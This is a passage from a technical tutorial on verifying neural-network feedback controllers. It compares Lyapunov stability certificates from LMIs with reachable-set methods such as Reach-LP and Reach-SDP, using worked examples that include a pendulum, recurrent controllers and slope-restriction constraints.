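| 5 | 0.200 | 1.020 |

The factor reaches 1 when tanh(r)/r = 2/9, at r ≈ 4.499. The local test thus recovers the true limit exactly.

The LMI changes only a little. With α now standing for the diagonal matrix of lower slopes, and upper slopes of 1, it becomes

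```
| AᵀPA − ρ²P − 2CᵀαΛC     AᵀPB + Cᵀ(I + α)Λ |
| BᵀPA + Λ(I + α)C        BᵀPB − 2Λ         |   ⪯ 0
```

The new term −2CᵀαΛC in the upper left block can offset the instability of A. In the example with r = 2, ρ = 1, P = 1 and λ = 1, the matrix has rows (−0.524, 0.402) and (0.402, −1.19) and is negative definite.

This exact match depends on the system having only one dimension. The state is also the neuron's input, so the sector holds on the same interval where V is below a given level. For an input v, the ratio tanh(v)/v is smallest at the ends of that interval, where it equals the sector's lower slope. There is also only one constraint, so using a multiplier adds no conservatism.

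None of this generally holds with more states and neurons. The true region of attraction is rarely an ellipsoid. The sectors allow every neuron to respond as weakly as possible at once, although in the real network some neurons are near zero while others are near their limits. The proof also requires V to fall at every step, which excludes starting states from which V rises at first but the loop still converges. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) review earlier methods in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* and call existing estimates of the region generally conservative. They note that LMI methods search for V within a class fixed beforehand, such as quadratic functions. A neural network trained to serve as V can follow a less regular boundary, but training checks the decrease at only finitely many points. A guarantee needs extra verification, which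 then certifies only a smaller set.

### Keeping the loop inside the assumed range

In the scalar example, a state between −2 and 2 clearly stays there. In general, the proof must show that the neuron inputs remain in the range where the local sectors hold. Yin and colleagues show this in four steps for a linear plant and a controller without memory.

1. Choose a range for the inputs of the first-layer neurons, centred on their values at the equilibrium.
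2. Pass this range through the network layer by layer to get ranges for the inputs of all later neurons.
3. Compute a local sector for each neuron from its range.
4. Search for P and the multipliers, subject to the LMI and to one further condition for each first-layer neuron, which keeps the ellipsoid inside the chosen range.

The second step uses interval arithmetic, which takes little compute but gives loose bounds. Suppose that two first-layer neurons both compute tanh(x) with |x| ≤ 1, and that a second-layer neuron has weights 1 and −2. Each output lies within ±0.76, so interval arithmetic gives ±2.28 for the second-layer input. That input is actually −tanh(x), which stays within ±0.76. The overestimate can grow with every layer.

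Biases affect the third step. If a neuron rests at an input v\* instead of zero, Yin and colleagues measure slopes from that point on the graph. The lower slope is that of the shallower of the two chords from the point to the ends of the range. In the earlier two-state loop with a bias of 0.3, the neuron rests at an input of about 0.59. If its input may vary by 1 in either direction, the lower slope is 0.39, compared with 0.76 for a neuron that rests at zero. A bias that pushes a neuron towards saturation therefore makes the loop harder to certify.

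The fourth step needs the additional condition because the LMI does not limit the size of the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. If P and Λ satisfy the LMI, so do P/100 and Λ/100, which make the ellipsoid ten times as wide. Without the condition, one could wrongly certify the interval from −10 to 10 in the scalar example with r = 2, although the loop diverges from most starting points in it.

Take an equilibrium at zero, and let W_i be the weights that turn the plant state into the input of first-layer neuron i. Over the ellipsoid, the largest value of this input is the square root of W_i P⁻¹ W_iᵀ. It stays within ±r_i exactly when

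W_i P⁻¹ W_iᵀ ≤ r_i²

By the Schur complement, this is the same as

```
| r_i²    W_i |
| W_iᵀ    P   |   ⪰ 0
```

which is linear in P, so the whole problem remains a semidefinite program. Later layers need no such condition, because their ranges follow from the first.

The proof of convergence is by induction. If x(k) lies in the ellipsoid, then V(x(k)) ≤ 1. By the containment condition, the inputs to the first layer are within their ranges at step k, and so are the inputs to all later layers. The local sectors therefore hold at step k, and the LMI implies that V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) ≤ 1, so x(k+1) is also in the ellipsoid. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid therefore never leaves it, which means the ellipsoid is forward invariant. Since the sectors hold at every step, V falls at every step by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance to the equilibrium, so the trajectory converges.

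*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) points out that a trajectory can start with neuron inputs within range and leave that range on its way to the equilibrium, after which the sector bound no longer holds. Constraining only the starting state is therefore not enough, so the paper estimates the region of attraction as the largest level set of V that it can certify as invariant.

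For their nonlinear pendulum task, Gu and colleagues bound the gravity term for angles up to 1.4 radians, but no condition in their theorem ensures that the angle stays in that range. The theorem's conclusion for every initial state x(0) therefore does not apply to that pendulum.

Wider ranges leave more room for the ellipsoid, but they also reduce the lower slopes of the sectors, which makes the LMI harder to satisfy and eventually infeasible. Yin and colleagues suggest using one half-width δ for all first-layer neurons, trying a grid of values up to the largest feasible one, and keeping the δ that gives the largest ellipsoid. In the scalar example, a wider range also makes the bound shrink more slowly. It halves about every 2.6 steps at r = 2 and about every 28 steps at r = 4.

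### The inverted pendulum

Yin and colleagues applied the method to a 0.15 kg, 0.5 m pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. They used reinforcement learning to train the controller, a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons that acts every 0.02 seconds. They held the biases at zero during training so that the upright position would be an equilibrium.

The motor delivers at most 0.7 Nm, but gravity exerts about 0.74 Nm on the pendulum when it is horizontal. A pendulum released from rest at 80 degrees from the vertical therefore falls whatever the controller does, so no global certificate can exist for this loop.

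They assumed first-layer inputs within ±0.1 and an angle within ±0.73 radians, about 42 degrees. They bounded the angle because they treated the difference between θ and sin θ as an error in a linear plant model. They modeled the motor limit as another sector-bounded function. If ū is the largest command the network can issue within the assumed ranges, the saturated command lies between 0.7/ū and 1 times the requested one.

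The solver found an ellipsoid in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and a check confirmed that it satisfies both assumptions. The paper plots the ellipsoid over simulated trajectories of the loop. Since tanh(0.1)/0.1 is 0.997, the first-layer neurons deviate from a straight line by at most about 0.3% in the certified region. The certificate therefore covers a region where the first layer is almost linear, and it gives little information about the network's behavior when its neurons saturate.

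### Two ways to adapt the region

La Bella and colleagues give two conditions that let the optimisation influence the shape or size of the sector region. They also apply to a recurrent controller, because its loop has the same standard form. In both cases the result is an invariant ellipsoid inside the region of attraction.

Their first condition builds on a known result for hard saturation. The function sat(v) equals v between −1 and 1 and stays at ±1 outside. The part that it cuts off is dz(v) = v − sat(v). For any row vector H_i,

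dz(v)(sat(v) + H_i ζ) ≥ 0 whenever |H_i ζ| ≤ 1

Inside the limits, the first factor is zero. Above the upper limit, it is positive, and the second factor is 1 + H_iζ, which cannot be negative. Below the lower limit, the first factor is negative and the second cannot be positive. The solver computes H_i along with P, so it can adjust the region where the constraint holds.

The inequality can fail for tanh, because tanh bends away from the line w = v even for small inputs. La Bella and colleagues therefore describe the gap sat(v) − tanh(v) with a second constraint. The gap always lies between 0 and 0.2384v, and its ratio to v is largest at v = 1. Solving one convex problem then gives the ellipsoid, and the problem can directly maximise the ellipsoid's volume or the radius of the largest ball inside it. The rows H_i make the problem larger, adding 2,550 unknowns to the 1,326 in P for 51 states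 and 50 neurons.

Their second condition, sector narrowing, is close to the method of Yin and colleagues. A parameter h sets the lower slope to h/(h + 1). For tanh, h = 1 gives a slope of 0.5, which holds for inputs up to about 1.92. For a fixed h the problem is an LMI with no extra unknowns, but finding a good h requires solving it repeatedly. Their algorithm first looks for a small feasible h, then raises it in steps and keeps the largest ellipsoid. La Bella and colleagues say that Yin and colleagues instead fix the sectors in advance, though the grid search over δ serves the same purpose.

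Sector narrowing certifies some region around the equilibrium exactly when the linearized loop is stable. The first condition can fail even then, because it bounds the gap between saturation and tanh by the same line, 0.2384v, however small the region is, although the gap itself vanishes quickly near zero. For x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.25 tanh(x), the linearized factor is 0.95, but allowing for a gap as large as the bound raises it to 1.2 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.2384 ≈ 1.01, so the condition fails.

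They compared the two conditions on a simulated chemical process in which the flow of an alkaline solution controls the pH. They trained an echo state network, a type of recurrent network, on 30,000 samples as a model of the plant. They then used each condition to design a feedback controller with integral action. The global condition gave no solution, as expected with an integrator. The design based on the first condition ran into numerical problems with more than 3 network states, whereas sector narrowing produced a controller at every size tested, up to 50. With 3 states, both worked, and the first condition gave the larger ellipsoid for comparable performance. In both designs, requiring better suppression of disturbances shrank the ellipsoid.

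That ranking need not hold for other loops. In x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.9 tanh(x), sector narrowing reaches the true limit of 4.499, while the first condition cannot certify beyond about 2.17. The first condition combines the weakest saturated response, at the edge of the region, with the largest gap between saturation and tanh, at |x| = 1. Choosing H_i cannot make up for this in one dimension, where only one direction is available. The size of the ellipsoids in the pH study is also hard to interpret physically, because they are in the state space of a network that reproduced the process data with a fit of 73%.

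A later paper, *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025), derives a generalised sector condition directly for activation functions common in recurrent networks. It proves an incremental property, which compares pairs of trajectories with each other instead of one trajectory with an equilibrium. Under mild assumptions, its conditions also always have a solution in a sufficiently small region. To enlarge the usable set, the paper uses the certified controller as a fallback inside model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead over a finite number of steps.

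### The ellipsoid of a recurrent controller

With a recurrent controller, the ellipsoid ζᵀPζ ≤ 1 lies in the space of joint states. An operator wants to know from which plant states the loop converges, given that the controller starts with a particular memory. The answer is the slice of the ellipsoid at the initial hidden state. If ξ(0) = 0 and the equilibrium is at zero, the slice is

xᵀP_x x ≤ 1

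where P_x is the upper left block of P. Yin and colleagues take the same step for the internal state of a filter in their second theorem. They also minimise the trace of P_x, not of P, so the solver enlarges the part of the ellipsoid that matters.

Consider an unstable plant that receives its command only from the controller's memory:

x⁺ = 1.2x − ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(0.8x − 0.6ξ)

The linearized loop has eigenvalues of 0.2 and 0.4. Assume that the neuron's input stays within ±2, so that the lower slope is 0.482. Then

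V = (1.2x − ξ)² + 0.1x²

falls at every step. Its first term is the square of the next plant state. The neuron's input stays within ±2 on the whole set V ≤ 9.43, so this set is invariant.

At ξ = 0, the set contains the plant states with |x| up to about 2.47. Its widest extent in x is about 9.7, but it reaches this only at ξ ≈ 11.7, a value that tanh can never produce. Quoting the widest extent as the certified region would be a serious error, because the real loop diverges beyond |x| ≈ 4.16 when ξ(0) = 0. The gap between 2.47 and 4.16 comes partly from the choice of V and of the assumed range. A range of ±2.3 and a weight of 0.05 on x² raise the bound on |x| at ξ = 0 to about 2.69.

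The range of certified plant states depends on the controller's memory. If a disturbance hits the plant when ξ = 0.9, the certificate covers values of x from −1.77 to 3.17 immediately afterwards. The interval is lopsided because the stored command is already pushing x downwards.

The example also shows why the bounds on the neuron inputs have to come from the ellipsoid itself. Starting from x = 2.4 with an empty memory, the controller issues no command at first, and x rises to 2.88 before it falls. (V drops from 8.87 to 7.07 in the same step.) The range of starting plant states therefore does not bound the later ones. Nor does |ξ| ≤ 1 solve the problem, because the neuron's input also contains 0.8x, and a bound on x for all future steps is part of what the proof has to establish. The containment condition must use the full row C_i of C, which contains the weights on both the plant state and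 the memory:

C_i P⁻¹ C_iᵀ ≤ r_i²

With biases, the ellipsoid is centred on the joint equilibrium (x\*, ξ\*). If the controller's memory starts at zero, the certificate covers only the initial plant states x for which (x, 0) lies in the ellipsoid. This set can be much smaller than the slice through the centre, ξ = ξ\*, and can be empty if ξ\* is large. Initialising the memory at ξ\* instead restores the central slice without changing P.

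## What stability certificates and reachable sets each establish

A certified ellipsoid shows which starting states the loop converges from. To keep a cart away from the end of its track, an operator also needs to know where the cart will be two seconds from now, which the ellipsoid indicates only roughly. Reachable sets provide this information for a fixed number of steps, and a loop can pass either test and fail the other.

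### Moving a set forward one step

Most reachability methods compute each enclosure from the one before, and they differ mainly in how they handle the network within a step.

The simplest approach bounds the controller and the plant separately. In the earlier loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.9 tanh(x), starting with |x| ≤ 1, the command −0.9 tanh(x) lies between −0.69 and 0.69. Combining every such command with every such x gives |x| ≤ 1.89 after one step, and repeating the calculation gives |x| ≤ 3.12 after two. The actual maximum of |x| is 0.51 after one step and 0.19 after two. The calculation overestimates |x| because it pairs x = 1 with a command of +0.69, which the controller issues only at x = −1.

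Everett and colleagues avoid this by keeping the command tied to the measurement. They use CROWN, an algorithm that encloses each activation function between two straight lines on the neuron's input range and combines the lines layer by layer. The result is a pair of linear bounds on the command:

a₁ᵀy + b₁ ≤ u ≤ a₂ᵀy + b₂

Substituting these into a linear plant model gives linear bounds on the next state. Maximizing a linear function over a polytope is a linear program, hence the name Reach-LP. If the current set is a box, an explicit formula gives the same answer without a solver and was more than ten times faster in the paper's tests.

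In the scalar example, tanh(x) stays within 0.082 of the line 0.762x when |x| ≤ 1. The next state is therefore within 0.074 of 0.515x, which gives |x| ≤ 0.59 after one step. Repeating the calculation on this smaller interval gives |x| ≤ 0.25 after two steps.

### Reach-SDP and the stability LMI

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, describe the activation functions by quadratic constraints, as the stability LMI does. Suppose that the state at step k lies in the ellipsoid V_k(ζ) ≤ 1, where V_k(ζ) = ζᵀP_kζ, and that we want an ellipsoid V_{k+1} ≤ 1 that contains the next state. In the notation used here, it is enough to find P_{k+1}, a number τ ≥ 0 and multipliers Λ such that

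V_{k+1}(ζ⁺) − 1 + τ(1 − V_k(ζ)) + 2wᵀΛ(v − w) ≤ 0 for all ζ and w

The term with τ adds the constraint that the state lies in the current ellipsoid, just as the term with Λ adds the constraints on the neurons. By the S-procedure, V_{k+1}(ζ⁺) ≤ 1 then holds for every state in that ellipsoid.

The stability LMI is a special case of this condition. Setting P_{k+1} = P_k/ρ² and τ = 1 cancels the constants and leaves the earlier requirement that V shrink by the factor ρ². A stability certificate therefore requires the next ellipsoid to be the current one scaled down by ρ. Since the same P then works at every step, one solution covers all future time. Reach-SDP allows a new shape at each step and can fit the true reachable set more closely, but the solver has to run again for each step, so it can cover only a finite number of steps.

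Hu and colleagues also allow polytopes instead of ellipsoids. The user chooses the directions of the faces, and a separate semidefinite program pushes each face inward as far as possible. They find that well-chosen faces give very tight sets, but choosing them becomes prohibitively hard in higher dimensions, where ellipsoids are more practical. They model a motor's limits by appending two ReLU layers to the network that clip the command exactly.

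Their first example is a double integrator, a mass that the controller pushes along a line in one-second steps. The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, trained to imitate a model predictive controller. They proved that if the mass starts at any position between 2.5 and 3, with a velocity within ±0.25, its position and velocity are both within ±0.25 after 6 steps, and neither violates its limits along the way. The enclosure at each step has eight faces, and each face requires one semidefinite program, so the proof takes 48 programs.

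The second example is a six-state quadrotor model controlled by a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The paper verifies that the loop, starting from a small ellipsoid with a radius of 0.05 in each position and 0.01 in each velocity, reaches a target region after 10 steps, or one second. It shows the tightness of the sets only in plots and gives no run times.

### Tightness and run time

Everett and colleagues ran Reach-SDP themselves and compared it with other methods on the double integrator, using a smaller network (two layers of 5 neurons) and a horizon of 5 steps.

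| Method | Run time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, network and plant bounded separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Interval propagation with adaptive splitting, network and plant bounded separately | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, starting set split into 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set split into 16 pieces | 670.26 | 12 |

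An error of 207 means that the computed set has 208 times the area of the smallest box around a cloud of simulated states, so it is roughly 14 times as long in each direction. These ratios make the overestimates look worse than they are, because the box around the simulated states shrinks towards a point as the controller brings the mass to rest. Even a small overestimate is then large by comparison.

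Splitting the starting set helps because two lines fit an activation function more closely over a narrow range. With 16 pieces, Reach-LP was about six times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP and took less than a hundredth of the time. These ratios depend on the implementation. In an earlier version of the comparison, published in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), split Reach-LP was about ten times tighter than Reach-SDP but only about twice as fast, taking 9.87 seconds instead of 20.31.

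The tightness of the reachable-set bounds can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the earlier paper, unsplit Reach-LP could not show that the mass ends within ±0.25 of the origin in both position and velocity, but Reach-SDP and both split variants could.

The gap in run time widens for deeper networks. With ten layers of 5 neurons, Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds and Reach-LP less than 0.75. Reach-LP also analyzed a quadrotor with bounded sensor noise and disturbances over 12 steps in 0.11 seconds, and a 270-state model of a space station component in about 25 seconds. The space station model is far larger than any system Hu and colleagues tried, but all of these plant models are linear. On a nonlinear oscillator, Everett and colleagues obtained noticeably looser sets.

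### How the error accumulates

In the scalar example, the bound from the two lines is 14% too wide after one step and 30% too wide after two. The extra width matters little there because the loop contracts strongly enough that the enclosure still shrinks. In a weakly damped loop, such as the rotating one in the introduction, the enclosure can grow without limit while the true set shrinks.

Everett and colleagues found that every method's error grew with the number of steps, and they list this accumulation as an open problem. One remedy they suggest is to compute the reachable set for several steps at once instead of recursively.

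Another remedy is to use star sets, which are more flexible. A star set consists of a centre plus a combination of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the coefficients. A linear map changes only the centre and the directions, so a star set can be passed through a linear plant exactly. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool for neural networks and control loops, states that when the plant is linear, star sets can eliminate the "explosion of conservativeness" seen with its polyhedron method.

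### Reachable sets for recurrent controllers

Hu and colleagues and Everett and colleagues consider only controllers without memory, but their methods, Reach-SDP and Reach-LP, apply unchanged to recurrent controllers when the loop is written in the standard form ζ⁺ = Aζ + Bw with w = φ(Cζ). In this form, ζ acts as the state of a larger linear plant, and φ(Cζ) acts as a one-layer controller without memory.

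Including the controller's memory raises the dimension of the reachable set. In the cart-pole task of Gu and colleagues, the joint state has 20 entries instead of 4. A Reach-SDP condition would have a 37 × 37 matrix, about the size of the 36 × 36 matrix in the stability LMI, but the solver would have to run at every step and, with polytopes, for every face. Splitting the initial set need not produce more pieces, though, if the controller always starts with the same memory, because only the four plant states then need splitting. Halving each of their ranges gives 16 pieces, whereas halving all 20 ranges would give about a million.

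Boxes are a poor choice for recurrent controllers because they discard the relation between the plant state and the memory. For example, consider

x⁺ = 0.3x − 0.2ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(0.5x + 0.4ξ)

starting from |x| ≤ 1 and ξ = 0. After one step, x and ξ always have the same sign, and their contributions to the next x nearly cancel. The true bound at step 2 is |x| ≤ 0.0043, but the box calculation lets x and ξ have opposite signs and gives 0.182, about 40 times too much.

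Unrolling preserves this relation. It copies the network once per time step and passes each copy's hidden values to the next, producing one large network without memory that ordinary verification tools can analyse. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, point out that unrolling n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)n neurons, and that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

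They avoid the copies by bounding the memory with an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and stays true after every step. Their toy network has one ReLU neuron that adds each input to its memory and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the goal is to prove that the output stays below 16 for 5 steps. The invariant is that the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1, when the memory is zero, and each step adds at most 3. So within 5 steps, the memory is at most 12 and the output at most 15.

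In general, they search for bounds of the form α(t − 1) and make two calls to a verification tool for networks without memory. The first call checks whether a candidate bound still holds after a step, and the second checks whether it implies the desired property. If the bound is too tight to pass the first check or too loose to pass the second, they adjust α and try again.

On a small network over 180 steps, the method took 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool RNSVerify hit its 24-hour time limit. A further experiment ran 2,850 queries on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each. The goal was to prove that small changes in the input could not raise the runner-up speaker's score above the winner's. The method proved 67% of the queries, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and the rest were inconclusive. Longer sequences were generally harder because the bounds grow with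 the time step t, while the actual neuron values usually do not.

These networks are easier to analyse than a control loop in one respect, because their inputs vary within a range fixed in advance, whereas a controller's measurements depend on its own earlier commands. An invariant for a control loop must therefore also cover the plant state. A Lyapunov function can prove that the loop stays near its equilibrium forever, but a bound that grows with time cannot.

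In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues studied networks that neuroscientists use as models of decision-making. According to Jacoby and colleagues, that paper computes invariant polytopes by fixed-point analysis, which looks for a set that stays the same from one step to the next. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) extended star sets to recurrent networks. They report that their exact method is 10 times faster than earlier ones and their over-approximation 100 to 5,000 times faster.

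*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes the closed loop itself using hybrid zonotopes. These sets combine continuous and binary variables, so they can represent non-convex shapes such as those that ReLU neurons produce.

### Both methods on one loop

The two-state loop whose certificate was worked out earlier allows a direct comparison:

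x⁺ = 0.3x + 0.2ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(0.5x + 0.4ξ)

Suppose the system starts with |x| ≤ 1 and ξ = 0. One step of interval arithmetic turns the box |x| ≤ a, |ξ| ≤ b into the box |x| ≤ 0.3a + 0.2b, |ξ| ≤ tanh(0.5a + 0.4b). Each certificate gives V(ζ(k)) ≤ ρ²ᵏV(ζ(0)), which bounds x after k steps.

| Step | Bound on \|x\| from boxes | From P = I, ρ² = 0.6 | From P = diag(2.5, 1), ρ² = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
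| 1 | 0.300 | 0.775 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.465 | 0.302 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.360 | 0.203 |

The boxes are much tighter. Their bounds on |x| are exact because all the weights in this loop are positive, so the largest x and the largest ξ occur together. Changing the sign of one weight can remove this advantage, as it did in the loop with −0.2ξ.

The certificates cover every later step without further computation. If the loop starts with |x| ≤ 10 instead, the certificates' bounds are ten times larger, but the boxes have to be recomputed.

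Both calculations use the discrete-time model, so neither covers what happens between time steps. In the quadrotor example of Hu and colleagues, the velocity limit is 1 and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the vehicle can move about 0.1 between consecutive enclosures, and an obstacle check needs at least that much margin.

### Where the two guarantees come apart

A loop can be safe for the whole horizon of a reachability analysis and still be unstable. Take x⁺ = 1.01x, starting from |x| ≤ 0.1, and suppose the plant is damaged at |x| = 0.2. The exact reachable set is |x| ≤ 0.110 after 10 steps and |x| ≤ 0.164 after 50, so an analysis over either horizon proves the loop is safe over that horizon. But from x = 0.1, the state first exceeds 0.2 at step 70. No stability certificate exists for this loop, so a failed search for one would at least have been a warning.

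The reverse also happens. The loop

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + 5x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂

is exponentially stable, since both eigenvalues are 0.9. Starting from (0, 1), x₁ is 5 after one step, peaks at about 19.4 at steps 9 and 10, and falls below 1 only at step 55. If there is a wall at x₁ = 10, the loop hits it on the way to its equilibrium. A reachable-set analysis over 10 steps would reveal this.

A certificate can still bound such transients. For this loop, V = x₁² + 693x₂² never rises, so a trajectory from (0, 1) keeps V at or below 693 and |x₁| at or below 26.3, which proves that it never hits a wall at 30. It would also never hit a wall at 22, but this certificate can't prove that.

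A loop can also stay bounded forever without converging. For example, x⁺ = −x alternates between x and −x. Every reachable set from |x| ≤ 1 is again |x| ≤ 1, so the loop is safe for all time if that interval contains no unsafe states. A motor in such a loop would keep reversing, which may be acceptable if the only concern is collisions, but not if wear matters.

### When reachable sets cover all future time

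Reachable sets computed over a finite horizon can also give a guarantee for all future times. If the enclosure at one step lies inside the enclosure at an earlier step, the analysis has already covered everything the loop can do next, so the enclosures computed so far contain the state at every later step.

This happens quickly in the two-state loop. The step-1 box is |x| ≤ 0.3, |ξ| ≤ 0.462, and the step-2 box is |x| ≤ 0.182, |ξ| ≤ 0.323. The step-2 box lies inside the step-1 box, so the step-1 box is forward invariant and |x| never exceeds 0.3 from step 1 onward. The starting set is not invariant, because it contains only states with zero memory and the first step can make the memory nonzero.

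Even if a loop maps a set strictly into itself, its state may not converge to an equilibrium. The loop x⁺ = −tanh(2x) maps the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from −0.964 to 0.964. But zero is an unstable equilibrium, and from any other starting state, the state ends up alternating between about 0.957 and −0.957.

Convergence follows if every scaled copy of the set also shrinks. In the two-state loop, |tanh(v)| ≤ |v| for all v. With this bound in place of tanh, a box with half-widths 0.3s and 0.462s maps into one with half-widths 0.182s and 0.335s for any s > 0. Each new half-width is at most 0.725 times the old one, so the larger of |x|/0.3 and |ξ|/0.462 falls by more than 27% at every step. This makes it a Lyapunov function whose level sets are boxes, so the two methods become the same in cases like this.

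Even when the loop is stable, often no enclosure fits inside an earlier one. Axis-aligned boxes have this problem in the rotating loop, whereas a disc around the origin shrinks by 10% in one step, which proves both invariance and convergence. Using an LMI to find an ellipsoid amounts to searching for a set that shrinks in this way.

### Reaching a certified region and then relying on the certificate

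The two methods work well together, because reachable sets are most accurate over the first few steps and a regional certificate needs no end date. Suppose that

- no enclosure up to step N touches an obstacle,
- the enclosure at step N lies inside a certified region of attraction that is forward invariant, and
- that region contains no obstacle.

Then the loop avoids the obstacles forever and converges from every state in the starting set, because the enclosures cover the steps up to N and the certificate covers all later steps.

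The unstable plant from the previous section shows how much this can add:

x⁺ = 1.2x − ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(0.8x − 0.6ξ)

The certified region is V ≤ 9.43, with V = (1.2x − ξ)² + 0.1x². If the controller starts with ξ = 0, the certificate covers |x| ≤ 2.47, but the loop converges up to |x| ≈ 4.16.

Interval arithmetic can close part of the gap, but not when it starts from the single interval 2.4 ≤ x ≤ 3.5. In that case the upper bound on x drops to 3.87 at step 4 and then rises again, because the box combines the largest x with the smallest command. If we split the interval into six pieces no wider than 0.2, every piece gives a box inside the certified region by step 6. For the top piece, from 3.3 to 3.5, the box at step 6 has x between 2.49 and 3.14 and ξ between 0.938 and 0.974, and V is at most 8.98 on it. By symmetry, the same holds for negative x, so the loop converges from every |x| ≤ 3.5,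 a range about 40% wider than the certificate alone could show.

The boxes also bound the transient. From x = 3.5, the state first rises to 4.2. Once it enters the certified region, |x| stays below 3.25 because |ξ| ≤ 1 at every later step. The state therefore never reaches a wall at 4.3 from any starting state in this range.

A box of joint states fits inside a certified ellipsoid if V stays within the ellipsoid's bound at every corner of the box, because a convex function takes its largest value over a box at a corner. A box in 20 dimensions has about a million corners, which a computer can still check. In higher dimensions, it is easier to enclose the state in an ellipsoid and test whether that ellipsoid lies inside the certified one.

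One can also work backwards from the certified region. Everett and colleagues compute sets of starting states that a given network steers into a target set after a stated number of steps. Common networks can't be inverted, since a ReLU neuron gives zero for every negative input. The method therefore first bounds the states from which some permitted command would reach the target, then keeps those from which every command within CROWN's linear bounds would reach it. The result is an under-approximation: every state in it reaches the target, but it leaves out some states that also do. Everett and colleagues demonstrated the method for one step of the double integrator, where a coarse grid left visible gaps and a 16 × 16 grid closed most of them. If the target were a polytope inside a certified region, such a set would extend that region.

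### Choosing between them

Disturbances are the remaining difference. Everett and colleagues add the largest possible sensor noise and disturbance to the bounds at each step, which they note that Reach-SDP does not do. The stability LMI has no term for disturbances either, but its result still limits their effect. Since √V is a norm, an additive disturbance d changes the contraction to

√V(ζ⁺) ≤ ρ√V(ζ) + √V(d)

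For the two-state loop with P = diag(2.5, 1) and ρ = 0.67, if a disturbance pushes x by at most 0.01 per step, |x| eventually stays within about 0.01/(1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.030. A constant push of 0.01 shifts the resting point to x ≈ 0.019, so the bound is fairly close. If the certificate is only regional, one must also show that the disturbance can't push the state out of the region.

| What one wants to know | Stability certificate | Reachable sets | Which to ask for |
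|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | All future time | A stated number of steps, or all future time if an enclosure fits inside an earlier one | Certificate for continuous operation; reachable sets for a manoeuvre with a fixed end |
| Convergence | Proved, with a rate if ρ < 1 | Not proved by enclosures alone, even if they stay bounded | Certificate |
| Obstacles | Avoided if they lie outside the invariant region, which may be much larger than the states actually visited | Avoided up to the horizon if no enclosure touches them | Reachable sets for nearby obstacles; both if the loop keeps running |
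| Disturbances | Bounded effect for all time, but often loosely, and only for small disturbances if the certificate is regional | Worst case included at each step if the method models them | Reachable sets for a short task; certificate for persistent disturbances |
| Transients | One bound for the whole trajectory, often loose | Separate bounds for each step, usually tighter early on | Reachable sets |

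## Tighter descriptions of the activation functions

The solver may find no P for any useful range of neuron inputs, even though the loop settles in every simulation and its linearization is stable. The simulations may have missed a starting state from which the loop diverges, or the sector constraint may be too loose. Besides the actual activation function, the constraint admits functions that rise, fall and rise again. Because it applies to each neuron and each step separately, it also admits neurons that follow a different function at every step. If any of these alternatives makes the loop unstable, no certificate can be found.

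The remedy is to add inequalities that the real activation function satisfies and some of the alternatives do not. Each inequality enters the LMI as another term with its own multiplier. The solver can set the multiplier to zero if the inequality doesn't help, so in theory an extra inequality only adds computing time.

### Slope restriction

Because the slopes of tanh and ReLU lie between 0 and 1, any two inputs v₁ and v₂ with outputs w₁ and w₂ satisfy

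(w₂ − w₁)((v₂ − v₁) − (w₂ − w₁)) ≥ 0

This is the sector inequality applied to differences. Suppose that inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 1 and 0. Both input-output pairs lie in the sector, but the left-hand side is −1 × 2 = −2 when it must be nonnegative, so no function with slopes between 0 and 1 can produce them.

If one of the two points is the origin, the slope inequality reduces to the sector condition. Slope restriction therefore adds nothing to the sector condition for a single neuron at a single step. It helps only when there is a second point on the same graph, which can come from another neuron at the same step or from the same neuron at another step.

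### Linking neurons that share an activation function

Using other neurons is cheaper, because P stays the same size. Take a loop with two identical neurons whose contributions cancel:

x⁺ = 0.5x + 2 tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x)

The real loop is x⁺ = 0.5x. With sector constraints alone, the first neuron may output x while the second outputs 0, which gives x⁺ = 2.5x, so no certificate exists. Both neurons have the same input, so the slope inequality becomes −e² ≥ 0, where e = w₁ − w₂. Take V = x² and add the inequality with a multiplier of 6:

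(0.5x + 2e)² − x² − 6e² = −0.75x² + 2xe − 2e²

This is negative unless x and e are both zero, which proves convergence. Exact copies are a contrived case, but the same inequality also ensures that any two neurons' outputs differ by no more than their inputs do.

For a whole network, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, add up the sector inequality for every neuron and the slope inequality for every pair, each with a non-negative weight. The sum has the form

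wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0

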